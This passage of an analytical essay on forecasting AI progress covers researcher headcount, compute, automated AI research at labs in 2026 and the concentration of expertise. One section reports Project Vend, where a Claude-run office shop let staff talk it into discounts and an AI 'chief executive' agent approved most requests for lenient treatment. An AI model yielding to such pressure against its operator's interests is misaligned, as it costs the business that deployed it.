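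American research effort has grown by an average of 4.3% a year since 1930. If the total grows at that rate, each year contains about 4.2 trials. Davidson sets p at about 1/1,266 so that a field growing this fast gets the same forecast as it would from calendar years. He estimates that AI's total has grown faster, at about 11% a year, or 10.5 trials. This implies about 671 failures by 2020 and a 1 in 1,937 chance of success on the next trial. With another 168 trials by 2036, the chance of success by then is 8%, nearly twice the calendar-year figure, even though faster growth also means more past failures.

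The 8% forecast depends on continued hiring. If the number of researchers grows 11% a year, the total would grow more than fivefold between 2020 and 2036. If the number of researchers stayed at its 2020 level, the total would grow only 2.7-fold, equivalent to 99 trials, and the forecast would be about 5%.

Davidson's method needs only the growth rate, so differences in ability affect it less than one might expect. If only one researcher in 100 can advance the most capable models, and that share never changes, the forecast is the same whether he counts everyone or only those researchers. But counting everyone gives the wrong forecast if the share changes. For example, if the work of capable researchers grew by only 3% a year while the whole field grew by 11%, the forecast should be about 3%, not 8%.

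Davidson wanted a count of researchers that adjusted for quality but couldn't find one. Growth estimates in his sources ranged from 3% to 21% a year, which gives forecasts from 3% to 11%. He relied mainly on the number of peer-reviewed papers, which can rise because more people are doing research, but also because conferences accept more papers or researchers split their work into smaller pieces. Job titles are no more reliable, since OpenAI and Anthropic give many of their researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff".

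When Davidson instead counts increases in the compute used for the largest training run, his central forecast rises to 15%. So his forecast for 2036 is 4%, 8% or 15%, depending on whether time, researchers or compute drives progress. He gives each a weight of 30% and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, which gives 8% overall. He says he chose these weights by intuition. The compute-based forecast looks dated. He put about half the weight on the largest training run by 2036 costing only $100 million, but by early 2025 the Brookings essay already described costs of hundreds of millions or billions. Under his more aggressive assumption of $100 billion, the compute-based forecast is about 20%.

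The method also doesn't account for how close AI has come to AGI. If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar-year forecast for 2036 drops from 4.2% to 2.6%, no matter how much the models have improved since 2020. Davidson lists this as a weakness and presents his result as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence.

### From headcount to progress

To use evidence about how fast AI is actually improving, forecasters need a formula that links research effort to results, which economists call an *idea production function*. Whitfill and Wu's formula for the improvement of algorithms is one. Davidson uses a simpler version from the economist Chad Jones:

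rate of improvement = δ × L × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and δ is a constant. Jones argued that φ must be below 1 because the number of researchers grew exponentially in the twentieth century, but technology improved by a roughly steady percentage each year. If φ were 1, that percentage should have risen as the number of researchers grew.

With φ below 1, steady growth requires ever more researchers, but a hiring freeze slows growth only gradually. Suppose φ is 0.5 and a technology is improving by 10% a year when its field stops adding researchers. The rate of improvement would take 20 years to fall to 5%. An observer who saw little change in the first year or two might wrongly conclude that researchers weren't the constraint.

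In Jones's formula as written here, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress, so forecasters usually add λ, the returns to headcount. Even that may not be enough. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that in such models a big enough research effort can always produce any result at once. It gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity would not double in ten minutes however many engineers joined the team, because they would have to find each improvement, install it and see how it works before starting on the next.

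The AI Futures Project's model calculates research effort by multiplying average taste by the number of experiments that a lab's coders and compute allow. Research effort makes software more efficient, and the model multiplies that efficiency by training compute to get *effective compute*, a single measure of how far AI has advanced. The forecasters use the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to estimate how much effective compute it would take to automate a lab's coding.

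In most runs of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, most progress towards AGI comes from software, so research labour matters a great deal. The model also allows for slower growth if labs run short of chips, investment, energy or people to recruit. The constraint also changes during a run. Once AI does all the coding, faster coding adds less and less because the lab lacks compute for more experiments, and research taste matters more.

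Small changes to such a model can move its forecast by years. In December 2025 the forecasters put full automation of coding about three to five years later than they had that April, and attributed more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters instead of 33. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. If chip supplies falter, the expected date would be later, regardless of hiring.

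### If 5% of the staff leave

Headcount models can also estimate what a lab would lose if some of its researchers left. Suppose 5% of the research staff resign and nobody replaces them, and λ is 0.5. If the people who leave are average, the remaining effort is 0.95 of what it was, and the pace is

0.95^0.5 = 0.975

so research slows by about 2.5%. If they are instead the best 5% and had supplied half of the lab's effective research input, the pace is

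0.5^0.5 = 0.707

and research slows by about 29%. The number of resignations is the same in both cases.

The table adds the two assumptions about the spread of ability from the earlier discussion of research taste.

| Assumption about the best 5% | Share of effective input | Slowdown if they leave |
|---|---|---|
| No better than the rest | 5% | 2.5% |
| Taste varies as the AI Futures Project assumes | 11% | 6% |
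| They do half the work | 50% | 29% |
| The 80/20 rule holds | 66% | 42% |

A 2.5% slowdown would delay a milestone that was four years away by about five weeks, and a 29% slowdown would delay it by about 20 months. If half of the progress comes from buying more compute, and those purchases continue at the same pace, the 20-month delay falls to about eight months.

The estimated slowdown also depends on where ability enters the formula. The calculation above counts a star as several ordinary researchers, so the penalty for working in parallel applies to the star's work too. In the AI Futures model, the penalty applies only to the number of coders, not to taste. If the best 5% supplied half of all taste, the slowdown in that model would be 49% instead of 29%. With the forecasters' own, much smaller spread of taste, it would be about 9%.

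Coelho asked how many of the best researchers would have to quit to halve frontier progress over the following year. If λ is 0.5, progress halves when the field loses three-quarters of its effective input. In a field of 10,000, about 1,250 people would have to quit under the 80/20 rule, or about 6,000 if ability varies only as much as the AI Futures Project assumes for research taste. If λ were 1 and the 80/20 rule held, about 70 resignations would be enough.

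Forecasters have so little evidence on how much researchers' contributions differ that they can't say whether 70 or 6,000 resignations would halve progress. News that a lab has lost 5% of its staff is therefore of little use to them unless they know who left and what work those people did.

### Slow corporations

Another way to find out how much researchers matter is to ask people to imagine a weaker lab, as Ryan Greenblatt and Lifland do in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025). Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote most of it, was mainly interested in how much automated researchers would speed up AI progress, but the first half of the argument is about human researchers.

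He describes two imaginary companies. NormalCorp resembles a future frontier lab, with 4,000 researchers and engineers, ten million H100s (a type of AI chip made by Nvidia) and a year to work. About 300 of its staff are experienced, and it has perhaps a fifth of the best 1,000 people in the world, but most of the others are like typical technology workers. SlowCorp has only 800 people, none of them better than the median at a frontier lab, and one week to work. It has 500 million chips, so its total compute equals NormalCorp's.

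Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. If he is right, equal compute falls far short of making up for having less time and fewer, weaker people. But his guess still leaves compute a large role. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of the time, and he assumes that its smaller staff makes it roughly another three times slower. Together these cut its labour about 150-fold, even before allowing for ability, whereas its progress would be only ten times smaller if NormalCorp needed the full tenth of its year.

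The SlowCorp thought experiment is less informative about star researchers, because it changes time, numbers and ability all at once. A version that isolated ability would keep the year and the 4,000 staff but make every one of them a median researcher. The two earlier estimates for an all-median lab put the loss at about 9% and 60%. People's intuitions about SlowCorp don't show which estimate is closer, since most of the loss they imagine probably comes from having only a week.

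One commenter calculated that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and doubted that anyone would know what to do with them. Labs have built their methods around the people and chips they have now. A company that had always worked with few people and many chips would have automated more of its experiments and learned to finish training runs in a day. SlowCorp's loss is therefore partly due to the sudden change, and a lab with years to adjust would probably lose less.

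Greenblatt then argues that if weaker, slower staff would slow a lab tenfold, much faster and better staff should speed it up at least tenfold, and his best guess is 20-fold. He considers the objection that a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the wheat crop, while a farmer with 100 times as much would gain little. For example, in the CES formula with labour and compute weighted equally and σ at 0.5, a lab with a tenth of the labour is 5.5 times slower, but one with ten times the labour is only 1.8 times faster.

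He doubts that this makes a big difference in AI, because the field has kept progressing while its compute changed enormously. He also imagines aliens who are 50 times slower than us and no better than our median researchers. They might conclude that faster workers would hardly help, and they would be wrong, so we should be wary of concluding the same about ourselves. This is a fair warning, but the aliens' chips would often stand idle because nobody had time to plan experiments, which would suggest to them that faster workers could help. In our case, at least one frontier researcher has described a backlog of experiments waiting to run.

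### Where top researchers study and work

Some forecasts compare countries instead of labs. MacroPolo's *The US-China AI Race Is a Talent Race* (2025) argues that the country that attracts elite researchers will win, because algorithms can be copied and compute can be bought, but such researchers are hard to replace. It points out that eight people invented the transformer, four developed ResNet (an influential design for image recognition) and about 30 formed the core team for GPT-3.

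The list of small teams is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes only successes. Nobody has counted the small, talented teams that achieved nothing. GPT-3's 30 people also had a compute budget that few other groups their size could have obtained. ResNet came from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, so it isn't obvious which country should get the credit.

MacroPolo, a think tank that specialised in China's economy, also produced the Global AI Talent Tracker, which follows researchers who publish at the NeurIPS conference from their first degrees to their current jobs. The essay sums up the pattern as "China trains them. America employs them." In the 2022 edition of the tracker, 47% of top researchers took their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there, compared with 42% in the United States.

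DeepSeek would have surprised anyone who relied on that summary. The essay is dated 1 February 2025, less than two weeks after the release of R1, and doesn't mention the company. The tracker's figures were a better warning than its slogan, because they showed China's share of working researchers rising from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022. But nobody could have predicted from those figures that a hedge fund manager would start a leading lab.

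Later research on DeepSeek's staff suggests that the picture of talent flowing to America was already out of date. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution (2025) traced about 200 researchers credited on the company's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. Liang had already told 36Kr in his 2024 interview that nobody on the team behind an earlier model, V2, had come back from overseas.

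Part of the problem was that the tracker measured each country's share of researchers, which is a poor guide to whether the country can staff one excellent lab. If the world has 5,000 top researchers, 11% of them is 550 people, more than twice the number on R1's author list. Many of DeepSeek's staff were also recent graduates, who had had little time to publish the conference papers that such trackers count.

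DeepSeek's success fits the view that capable researchers matter most, provided that China had more of them than people assumed. But it doesn't show that researchers are China's tightest constraint now. Suppose a country has researchers at a level of 1 and compute at 0.25, with equal weights and σ at 0.5. Having 50% more researchers would raise its output by 7%, while having 50% more chips would raise it by 36%. For such a country, a forecast based on where graduates choose to work would miss most of what limits output. Liang's complaint in 2024 about the embargo on advanced chips suggests that DeepSeek was in a similar position.

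### When everything grows at once

These questions are hard to settle from past data because researchers and compute have grown together. Suppose that every two years a field doubles its researchers, quadruples its chips and doubles its rate of progress. Three explanations fit this record perfectly. The rate of progress may be proportional to the number of researchers alone, to the square root of the number of chips alone, or to the square root of researchers multiplied by the fourth root of chips. If the number of chips then stops growing while the number of researchers doubles again, the rate of progress will double under the first explanation, stay the same under the second, and rise by 41% under the third.

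Davidson faced this problem when he compared research with compute. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given score in image recognition 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. Total researcher-years had roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of compute. But compute for experiments had also grown very fast in those years, and may account for some of the improvement in algorithms.

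Computing power can also affect hiring. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers care deeply about access to computing power when choosing where to work. A lab that opens a large data centre may therefore attract better researchers, and a forecaster who looks only at hiring will credit those researchers with progress that came from the added computing power.

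### What to watch

Different figures are useful depending on which input is the binding constraint.

| Binding constraint | Useful figures | Misleading figures |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | How many people have led a frontier training run, and whether a lab's models improve after it hires such people without adding chips | Total staff, papers published, job titles |
| Commercial leaders | How long a well-equipped lab takes to back an approach that a rival has shown to work, and how many new labs reach the frontier | Money raised, executive pay |
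| Compute | How long approved experiments wait for chips, and whether progress speeds up when a data centre opens | Total chips owned, including those that serve users |

Outsiders can track some of these indicators, such as the number of new labs at the frontier or the opening of data centres. Labs rarely publish the most useful one, which is how long researchers wait to run experiments. If a lab doubled its research staff and the average wait rose from two weeks to six, a forecaster should expect much less from the next round of hiring. If the wait stayed at two weeks and the models improved faster, researchers would look like the tighter constraint.

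Headcount will become a poorer guide to progress as AI systems do more of the research, because a lab could then speed up without hiring anyone. Axios reports that some researchers already worry about losing their bargaining power. The AI systems would run on the lab's own chips. In Greenblatt's scenario for a fully automated company, running the AI researchers takes a fifth of all compute, which leaves less for their experiments. Forecasters would need to know how such a company divides its chips between the two uses.

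## AI systems as researchers or as executives

How a fully automated lab should divide its chips depends on what its AI researchers would do with them. Byrnes asked much the same question of the commenter who said that superintelligence needs a billion Ilya Sutskevers, not a billion Sam Altmans. In the thread under *Foom & Doom 1*, the commenter had argued that language models were completing longer and longer tasks and could sometimes solve mathematical problems that would take a doctoral student hours or days. The commenter saw no reason why such a model couldn't eventually become an excellent AI researcher, and thought that once it did, nobody would need it to run a company.

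That last point seems right, since frontier labs already have people to run them. It is less clear what a billion artificial researchers would add.

### What the billion Sutskevers would do

Byrnes said the copies might invent a better kind of AI, in which case he and the commenter disagreed less than it seemed. Or the copies might build endless datasets and practice environments for language models, which seemed to him very unlike how people learn.

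His example is running a restaurant. He says people who expect language models to become AGI would collect emails and files from many successful restaurateurs and train a model on them, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. No human owner has ever learned the trade that way. Such projects can be slow and expensive, and sometimes the data doesn't exist. Another commenter replied that this hardly matters if AI systems can do the work quickly and cheaply. The commenter added that people would also make training material for themselves if what one person learned passed to everyone else. This is a good answer for restaurants, since there are plenty to learn from, but a weaker one for founding a company on an idea that nobody has tried.

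If copies of an AI system that matches Sutskever can invent a better method, progress could jump soon after such a system exists, so forecasters should try to predict when one will arrive. If the copies mostly build datasets and environments, AI will improve one skill at a time, and more slowly where good data is hard to get.

Byrnes expects people to find the new method, probably within 5 to 25 years. He thinks language models will help them about as much as Google and standard programming tools have. If he is right, the share of a lab's research that AI does is very weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

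### Waiting for chips

Suppose a lab has ten million chips, as many as NormalCorp in Greenblatt's thought experiment. It uses two million to run a billion AI researchers, generously assuming 500 per chip, and keeps eight million for experiments. If a useful experiment takes 1,000 chips for a day, the lab can run 8,000 experiments a day. Each researcher can then run one experiment every 125,000 days, or about 342 years.

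The copies could use the time to check each other's code, work with tiny models and argue about which experiments to run on the chips. Davidson's high estimate of how far progress could go with fixed compute depends on gains like these. But the lab would benefit mainly from choosing the right 8,000 experiments, and a billion copies may not choose them much better than one copy would.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, points out that copies of a model share its biases. He suggests that two different physicists, Einstein and Niels Bohr, may have developed quantum mechanics faster than 100 copies of Einstein would have.

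Suppose a lab has a billion copies of an AI system estimate how promising an idea is. Half of the variance in their errors comes from a bias that all copies share, and the other half is independent between copies. Averaging the billion estimates removes the independent half, so the typical error falls to √0.5, or 71%, of a single copy's. Averaging only ten would reduce it to 74%, so the remaining copies would improve the lab's judgement only slightly.

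Trammell expects this weakness to shrink because developers can reshape an artificial network far more easily than a human brain. They could eventually make a team of AI researchers more varied than any human one. AI researchers would also have some advantages from the start. New copies would begin with everything the others know, could read each other's experiment logs without years of education, and presumably wouldn't leave to found a rival lab.

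Other delays remain no matter how well the copies cooperate. Many of the computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones to finish, so extra chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but there is a limit to how much they can shorten each one.

### Whether the loop speeds itself up

The number of copies a lab can use matters so much because automated research could speed up further research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) considers AI systems that do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. But ideas also become harder to find, which slows this process.

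Forethought estimated that the efficiency of language-model software had been doubling about every six months, probably faster than the number of human researchers had been growing. In its model, this means that the loop accelerates.

Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, and the first takes six months. If the number of researchers also doubles each time, the next doubling takes 6 × 1.41/2, or 4.2 months, and the one after that takes 3. If this pattern continued indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would happen in less than 21 months, so some other limit would have to break the pattern.

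For Trammell, that something is the ability to divide up research and put the results together again. In his model, effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the research effort available or the technology for coordinating it:

effective research = min(research effort, the most that a lab can coordinate)

The table continues the example with invented numbers for how fast the lab's ability to coordinate researchers improves.

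| Growth in useful researchers with each doubling of efficiency | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (coordination keeps up) | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 times | 6 months | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 1.41 times | 6 months | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

In the bottom row, the lab has more AI researchers every month but never gets faster. Past data can't show which row is realistic, because no lab has had to coordinate a million researchers. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

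A shortage of chips could also stop the loop. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the evidence on how well research labour can replace chips is inconclusive. Forethought says the months needed to train each new model are another obstacle, but thinks better software could shorten training.

### AI research at the labs in 2026

AI systems already do much of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic, by the companies' own account. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work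 people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, which would come to more than $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. Byrnes's comparison with Google and programming tools looks harder to defend at that level of use, although he was talking about who will discover the next kind of AI, which these figures don't measure.

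The agents still need a lot of help. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also reports that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. That share probably understates the agents' part in planning, because a decision about what to try next may take only a paragraph, while the code for it may take thousands of lines.

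OpenAI's researchers also each ran more experiments in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, though it had much more compute by then. A security restriction that month gives better evidence of their demand for chips. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, and the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. If researchers had been the scarce input, more of the chips should have sat idle, though some of the replacement work may not have been worth much.

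In September, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that the company drew on Slack messages and other internal records, and used a scale from Epoch AI. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at that level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

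Doing a large share of the work does not bring an equally large gain in speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the company would finish 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. This is an example of *Amdahl's law*, by which the steps nobody has sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become the constraint at Anthropic.

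Faster progress is still worth worrying about before AI research is fully automated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of a risk report that Anthropic published in February, criticises the company for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before then. METR also doubts the value of asking staff how much AI helps them, because it has found in its own research that people answer such questions inaccurately.

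### Following a plan and making one

AI systems do best when somebody has already defined the problem. The Next Web reported that nine copies of Claude, working in parallel on a research problem that Anthropic set, recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23%. This suggests that a few copies can work together productively, but people had chosen the problem and the way to score it.

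Anthropic has also tried to test Claude's judgement. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a test in which Claude suggested a better next step at 64% of 129 moments where human researchers had made a poor choice. This selection favours Claude because it leaves out the decisions that researchers made well, where Claude might have done worse. If the 129 moments came from 1,000 decisions, for example, Claude would have improved about 83 decisions, but if it had chosen worse than the researchers in 10% of the other 871, it would have made 87 worse.

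*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), a study independent of the labs, came closer to testing whole projects. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two cases are very few, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Still, the result fits the companies' own description of agents as good at carrying out research but needing people to direct it.

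### Running a business

The best-known tests of AI systems in business have involved selling snacks and soft drinks, on a far smaller scale than Byrnes's company with $1 billion in revenue. For *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude sold some goods for less than they cost and let staff talk it into discounts. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind.

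A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went much better. With newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, the business mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic had also added another AI agent as chief executive to keep the shopkeeper disciplined. This agent helped less than the other changes, and approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good player could make about $63,000. Several generations of models have come out since, so the gap may now be much smaller.

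AI looks further along in research than in business, but people have measured the two differently. The companies' research figures count work done under supervision, whereas in the shop tests a model has to do nearly the whole job alone. Agents also fell short when Kirgis and colleagues asked them for complete research papers. Labs have more reason to train models for research than for shopkeeping, and a coding experiment can return a score within hours, while the effects of a bad pricing policy may take months to show. Running a vending machine also tests very little of what Altman does, because it doesn't involve persuading investors to pay for a data centre.

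### Whose skill is it to choose?

In these tests, AI systems most clearly lack the ability to decide what is worth doing, which both researchers and executives need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this ability as the last stage of an ordinary career. New employees fix faults that others have identified, more experienced ones work out for themselves how to reach a goal, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter.

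One of Byrnes's readers said that most people also have a manager who assigns their tasks. Byrnes partly agreed, but thought this could reflect a lack of motivation as well as a lack of ability. Byrnes also thought that almost anyone can carry out projects well beyond what current language models can do. Whatever the reason workers need direction, they take up the time of someone who can give it.

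Choosing a direction for a lab takes both technical and commercial judgement. Suppose one approach has a 30% chance of working and costs $100 million to try, and another has a 60% chance and costs $5 billion. A researcher with good taste can estimate those odds. The decision to spend $5 billion also depends on whether the company could survive losing it, what rivals are doing and how much more investors would provide. An AI system could be excellent at the technical judgement and poor at the commercial. OpenAI needed both for its bet on scale, which Sutskever had argued for.

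So the commenter's billion Sutskevers would already have some of the skill attributed to Altman in the contrast. But the AI systems of 2026 are closer to interns, as OpenAI calls them, and adding interns makes the people who can direct them relatively scarcer. If a research director can properly assess 20 proposals a week, and agents increase the number submitted from 20 to 200, the director must ignore most of them or judge them badly. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Until AI systems acquire good research taste, then, automation could make the few people who have it more valuable.

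Executives would still have to raise money and secure chips. Better AI might not take over those jobs even if it had the skill, because investors and chip suppliers want somebody who can sign a contract and answer for it in court. But a lab needs so few executives that relying on humans for these jobs would do little to slow it if it had enough AI systems that could match top researchers.

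## Why expertise gathers in a few labs, and what follows

Labs need people to direct AI systems until those systems can match the best researchers. Almost everyone with recent experience training a frontier model works for a handful of companies. Most published measures of concentration cover more than this group.

### Measuring the concentration

In 2024, 63% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry and 32% in universities, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. Among those who went into industry, academia or government, industry's share fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. The share fell because the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145, while the number entering industry rose only slightly, from 280 to 288.

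These figures cover only first jobs. A graduate who spends a year at a university and then joins OpenAI still counts as an academic. "Industry" includes banks and carmakers, and the survey leaves out people who trained abroad or have no doctorate.

Model production looks far more concentrated. Stanford HAI reports that companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI listed for 2025, while universities working alone produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42. But Epoch AI picks the models by hand, partly for record-breaking performance, which usually takes a lot of compute. The list is therefore a better guide to who can afford to train large models than to who has the ideas. A university group that invented a training method every lab adopted might not appear on it.

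A third measure tracks workers as they change jobs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traced moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. In 2022 the top tenth of recruiting companies hired 73% of the AI workers who moved, up from 56% in 2010. AI hiring was still less concentrated than hiring of other workers, for whom the figure stayed near 83%.

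The leading companies also changed more often. In the United States, an average of 73% of the companies at the core of the AI network stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 91% in the network for other workers. At those rates, if no company that dropped out came back, 20% of the AI core would remain after five years, compared with 61% of the other core.

However, the data stop in 2022 and leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private companies. Li and colleagues also identified AI workers by searching job titles and descriptions for 213 terms. This group is much wider than capable researchers, which helps explain why Walmart and General Motors are among the ten most central American companies.

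Baviskar and colleagues looked at a more select group, the former students of the most cited AI scientists. Among those working in industry, the share at the largest technology companies doubled from about 10% in 2010 to 20.9% in 2023, but about four in five still worked elsewhere. So people with excellent training in AI are spread widely, even though experience with frontier models is concentrated in a few labs. Counting the people at each lab who have led a frontier training run would measure that concentration directly, but labs don't publish those numbers.

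### What draws people in and keeps them

Compute is the most obvious reason researchers gather in a few labs. In the earlier example, a convincing test of an idea took 1,500 chips for a month. A university with 300 such chips would need five months for one test, and in that time a lab with 30,000 chips for experiments could run 100.

Labs also know a great deal that they haven't published. In 2025, the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models did not release their training code. New recruits can learn from colleagues what worked and what failed.

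Some of this knowledge is secret but could be written down. The rest is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people learn by doing and pass on better in person than through documents. An engineer who has watched many training runs may sense from a graph that one is about to go wrong, without being able to explain how. Baviskar and colleagues describe frontier AI knowledge as highly tacit. A rival who obtains a lab's documents gets the secrets but not the know-how, so hiring the lab's people is worth more.

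Pay attracts researchers, and shares in a company that is still private give them a reason to stay. Suppose a lab grants a researcher shares worth $4 million, which she receives in four equal yearly parts, and the company's value triples in the first year. If she leaves after that year, she keeps $3 million and gives up $9 million. A rival would have to offer $9 million just to match what she already expects.

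Some employers also use *non-compete clauses*, which bar an employee from joining a rival for a set period after leaving. Courts in California generally refuse to enforce them, but British courts will enforce reasonable ones. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some staff in Britain away from competitors for up to a year on full pay, which is a long time in a field where methods go out of date so fast.

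Non-compete clauses can help a lab keep its staff. Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, apparently by accident, and *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors there then changed employers less often. The effect was strongest for narrow specialists, which many AI researchers are. But the largest cluster of frontier labs is in California, where employers can't enforce these clauses against researchers who leave for a rival, so non-competes don't explain why so much expertise is in so few labs.

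### Know-how that can disappear

If tacit knowledge is held by people who work together, it might be lost when they separate. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined this possibility in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), for which they interviewed designers at America's nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers knew the physics and had powerful computer programs, but they said their work depended on judgement. The programs simplified what happens in an explosion, so designers had to know when to trust them. Newcomers acquired that judgement over years by working with experienced designers and comparing predictions with test results.

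MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if people stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, and nobody trained successors, the know-how would fade. A country that wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent much of it, even if it still had the documents.

Part of the evidence for the importance of know-how comes from the history of the atomic bomb's spread. Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs, opened in 1943 and tested one a little over two years later. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the design, but the Soviets didn't test a bomb until 1949. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, and still took more than five years from its decision in 1947 to its first test. These dates exaggerate the importance of know-how, because having to build reactors to produce plutonium also slowed both countries, much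 as the need for chips slows AI development.

A later American case is harder to dismiss. Around 2000 the government decided to refurbish an old warhead that contained a secret material code-named Fogbank. The original manufacturers had kept few records, and most of the people who made it had retired or left. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency no longer knew how to make Fogbank. Engineers eventually discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity. The original workers had not recognised its importance, so they might not have recorded it even if they had kept better records.

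In AI, departures have so far spread know-how instead of destroying it. Researchers who leave one lab usually join another that has chips, so they keep practising and teach new colleagues. Computers also record code and results automatically, so a lab is less likely to lose a process than a 1980s factory was.

The nuclear case is more relevant to a long halt in frontier training, in which people would both scatter and stop practising. After a ten-year halt, labs would probably restart more slowly than you would expect from their records. But chips would presumably have improved by then, and AI systems might reconstruct some of the know-how from old experiments.

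### Which follows which?

Researchers join labs that have chips, and investors buy chips for labs that have famous researchers. Which comes first matters for the main claim. If researchers follow compute, anyone who can pay for a data centre also gets good staff, so the people who can raise that money are the tighter constraint. If compute follows researchers instead, anyone with the right scientists can find leaders and money fairly easily, which is premise 3.

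There is evidence for both answers. Top researchers reportedly care a great deal about compute when they choose an employer, yet famous founders have raised billions for compute before they had a product. Compute alone isn't enough to keep people, since at least half of xAI's founders left despite its enormous data centres.

Li and colleagues found that past hiring helps a company hire more people. They estimate that in the United States, a company with ten times as many past AI hires as another attracts about 11 times as many new ones. The figure is about 17 in Southeast Asia, and about 9 for workers outside AI in the United States. But companies with many past hires usually also have more money and chips, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may partly reflect lasting differences in how attractive companies are.

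Whether researchers attract compute or compute attracts researchers probably depends on the size of the lab. A famous scientist attracts the first billion or two dollars for compute. At OpenAI's scale, most of the money comes from customers and from investors who expect many more customers, and researchers join partly for the chips that money buys.

A good test of whether researchers follow compute would be a lab whose data centre opened late for reasons unrelated to research, such as a slow grid connection. If strong candidates turned the lab down until the data centre opened, they were following the compute. Only the lab would have the hiring records to check this.

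### Teachers and open results

When a professor joins a company, a university loses a teacher as well as a researcher. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied such departures from 2004 to 2018 in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*. Students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. If the departures also reduce the number of students who become researchers, labs that hire professors will have fewer researchers to hire later, but each lab has little reason to stop while its rivals keep hiring.

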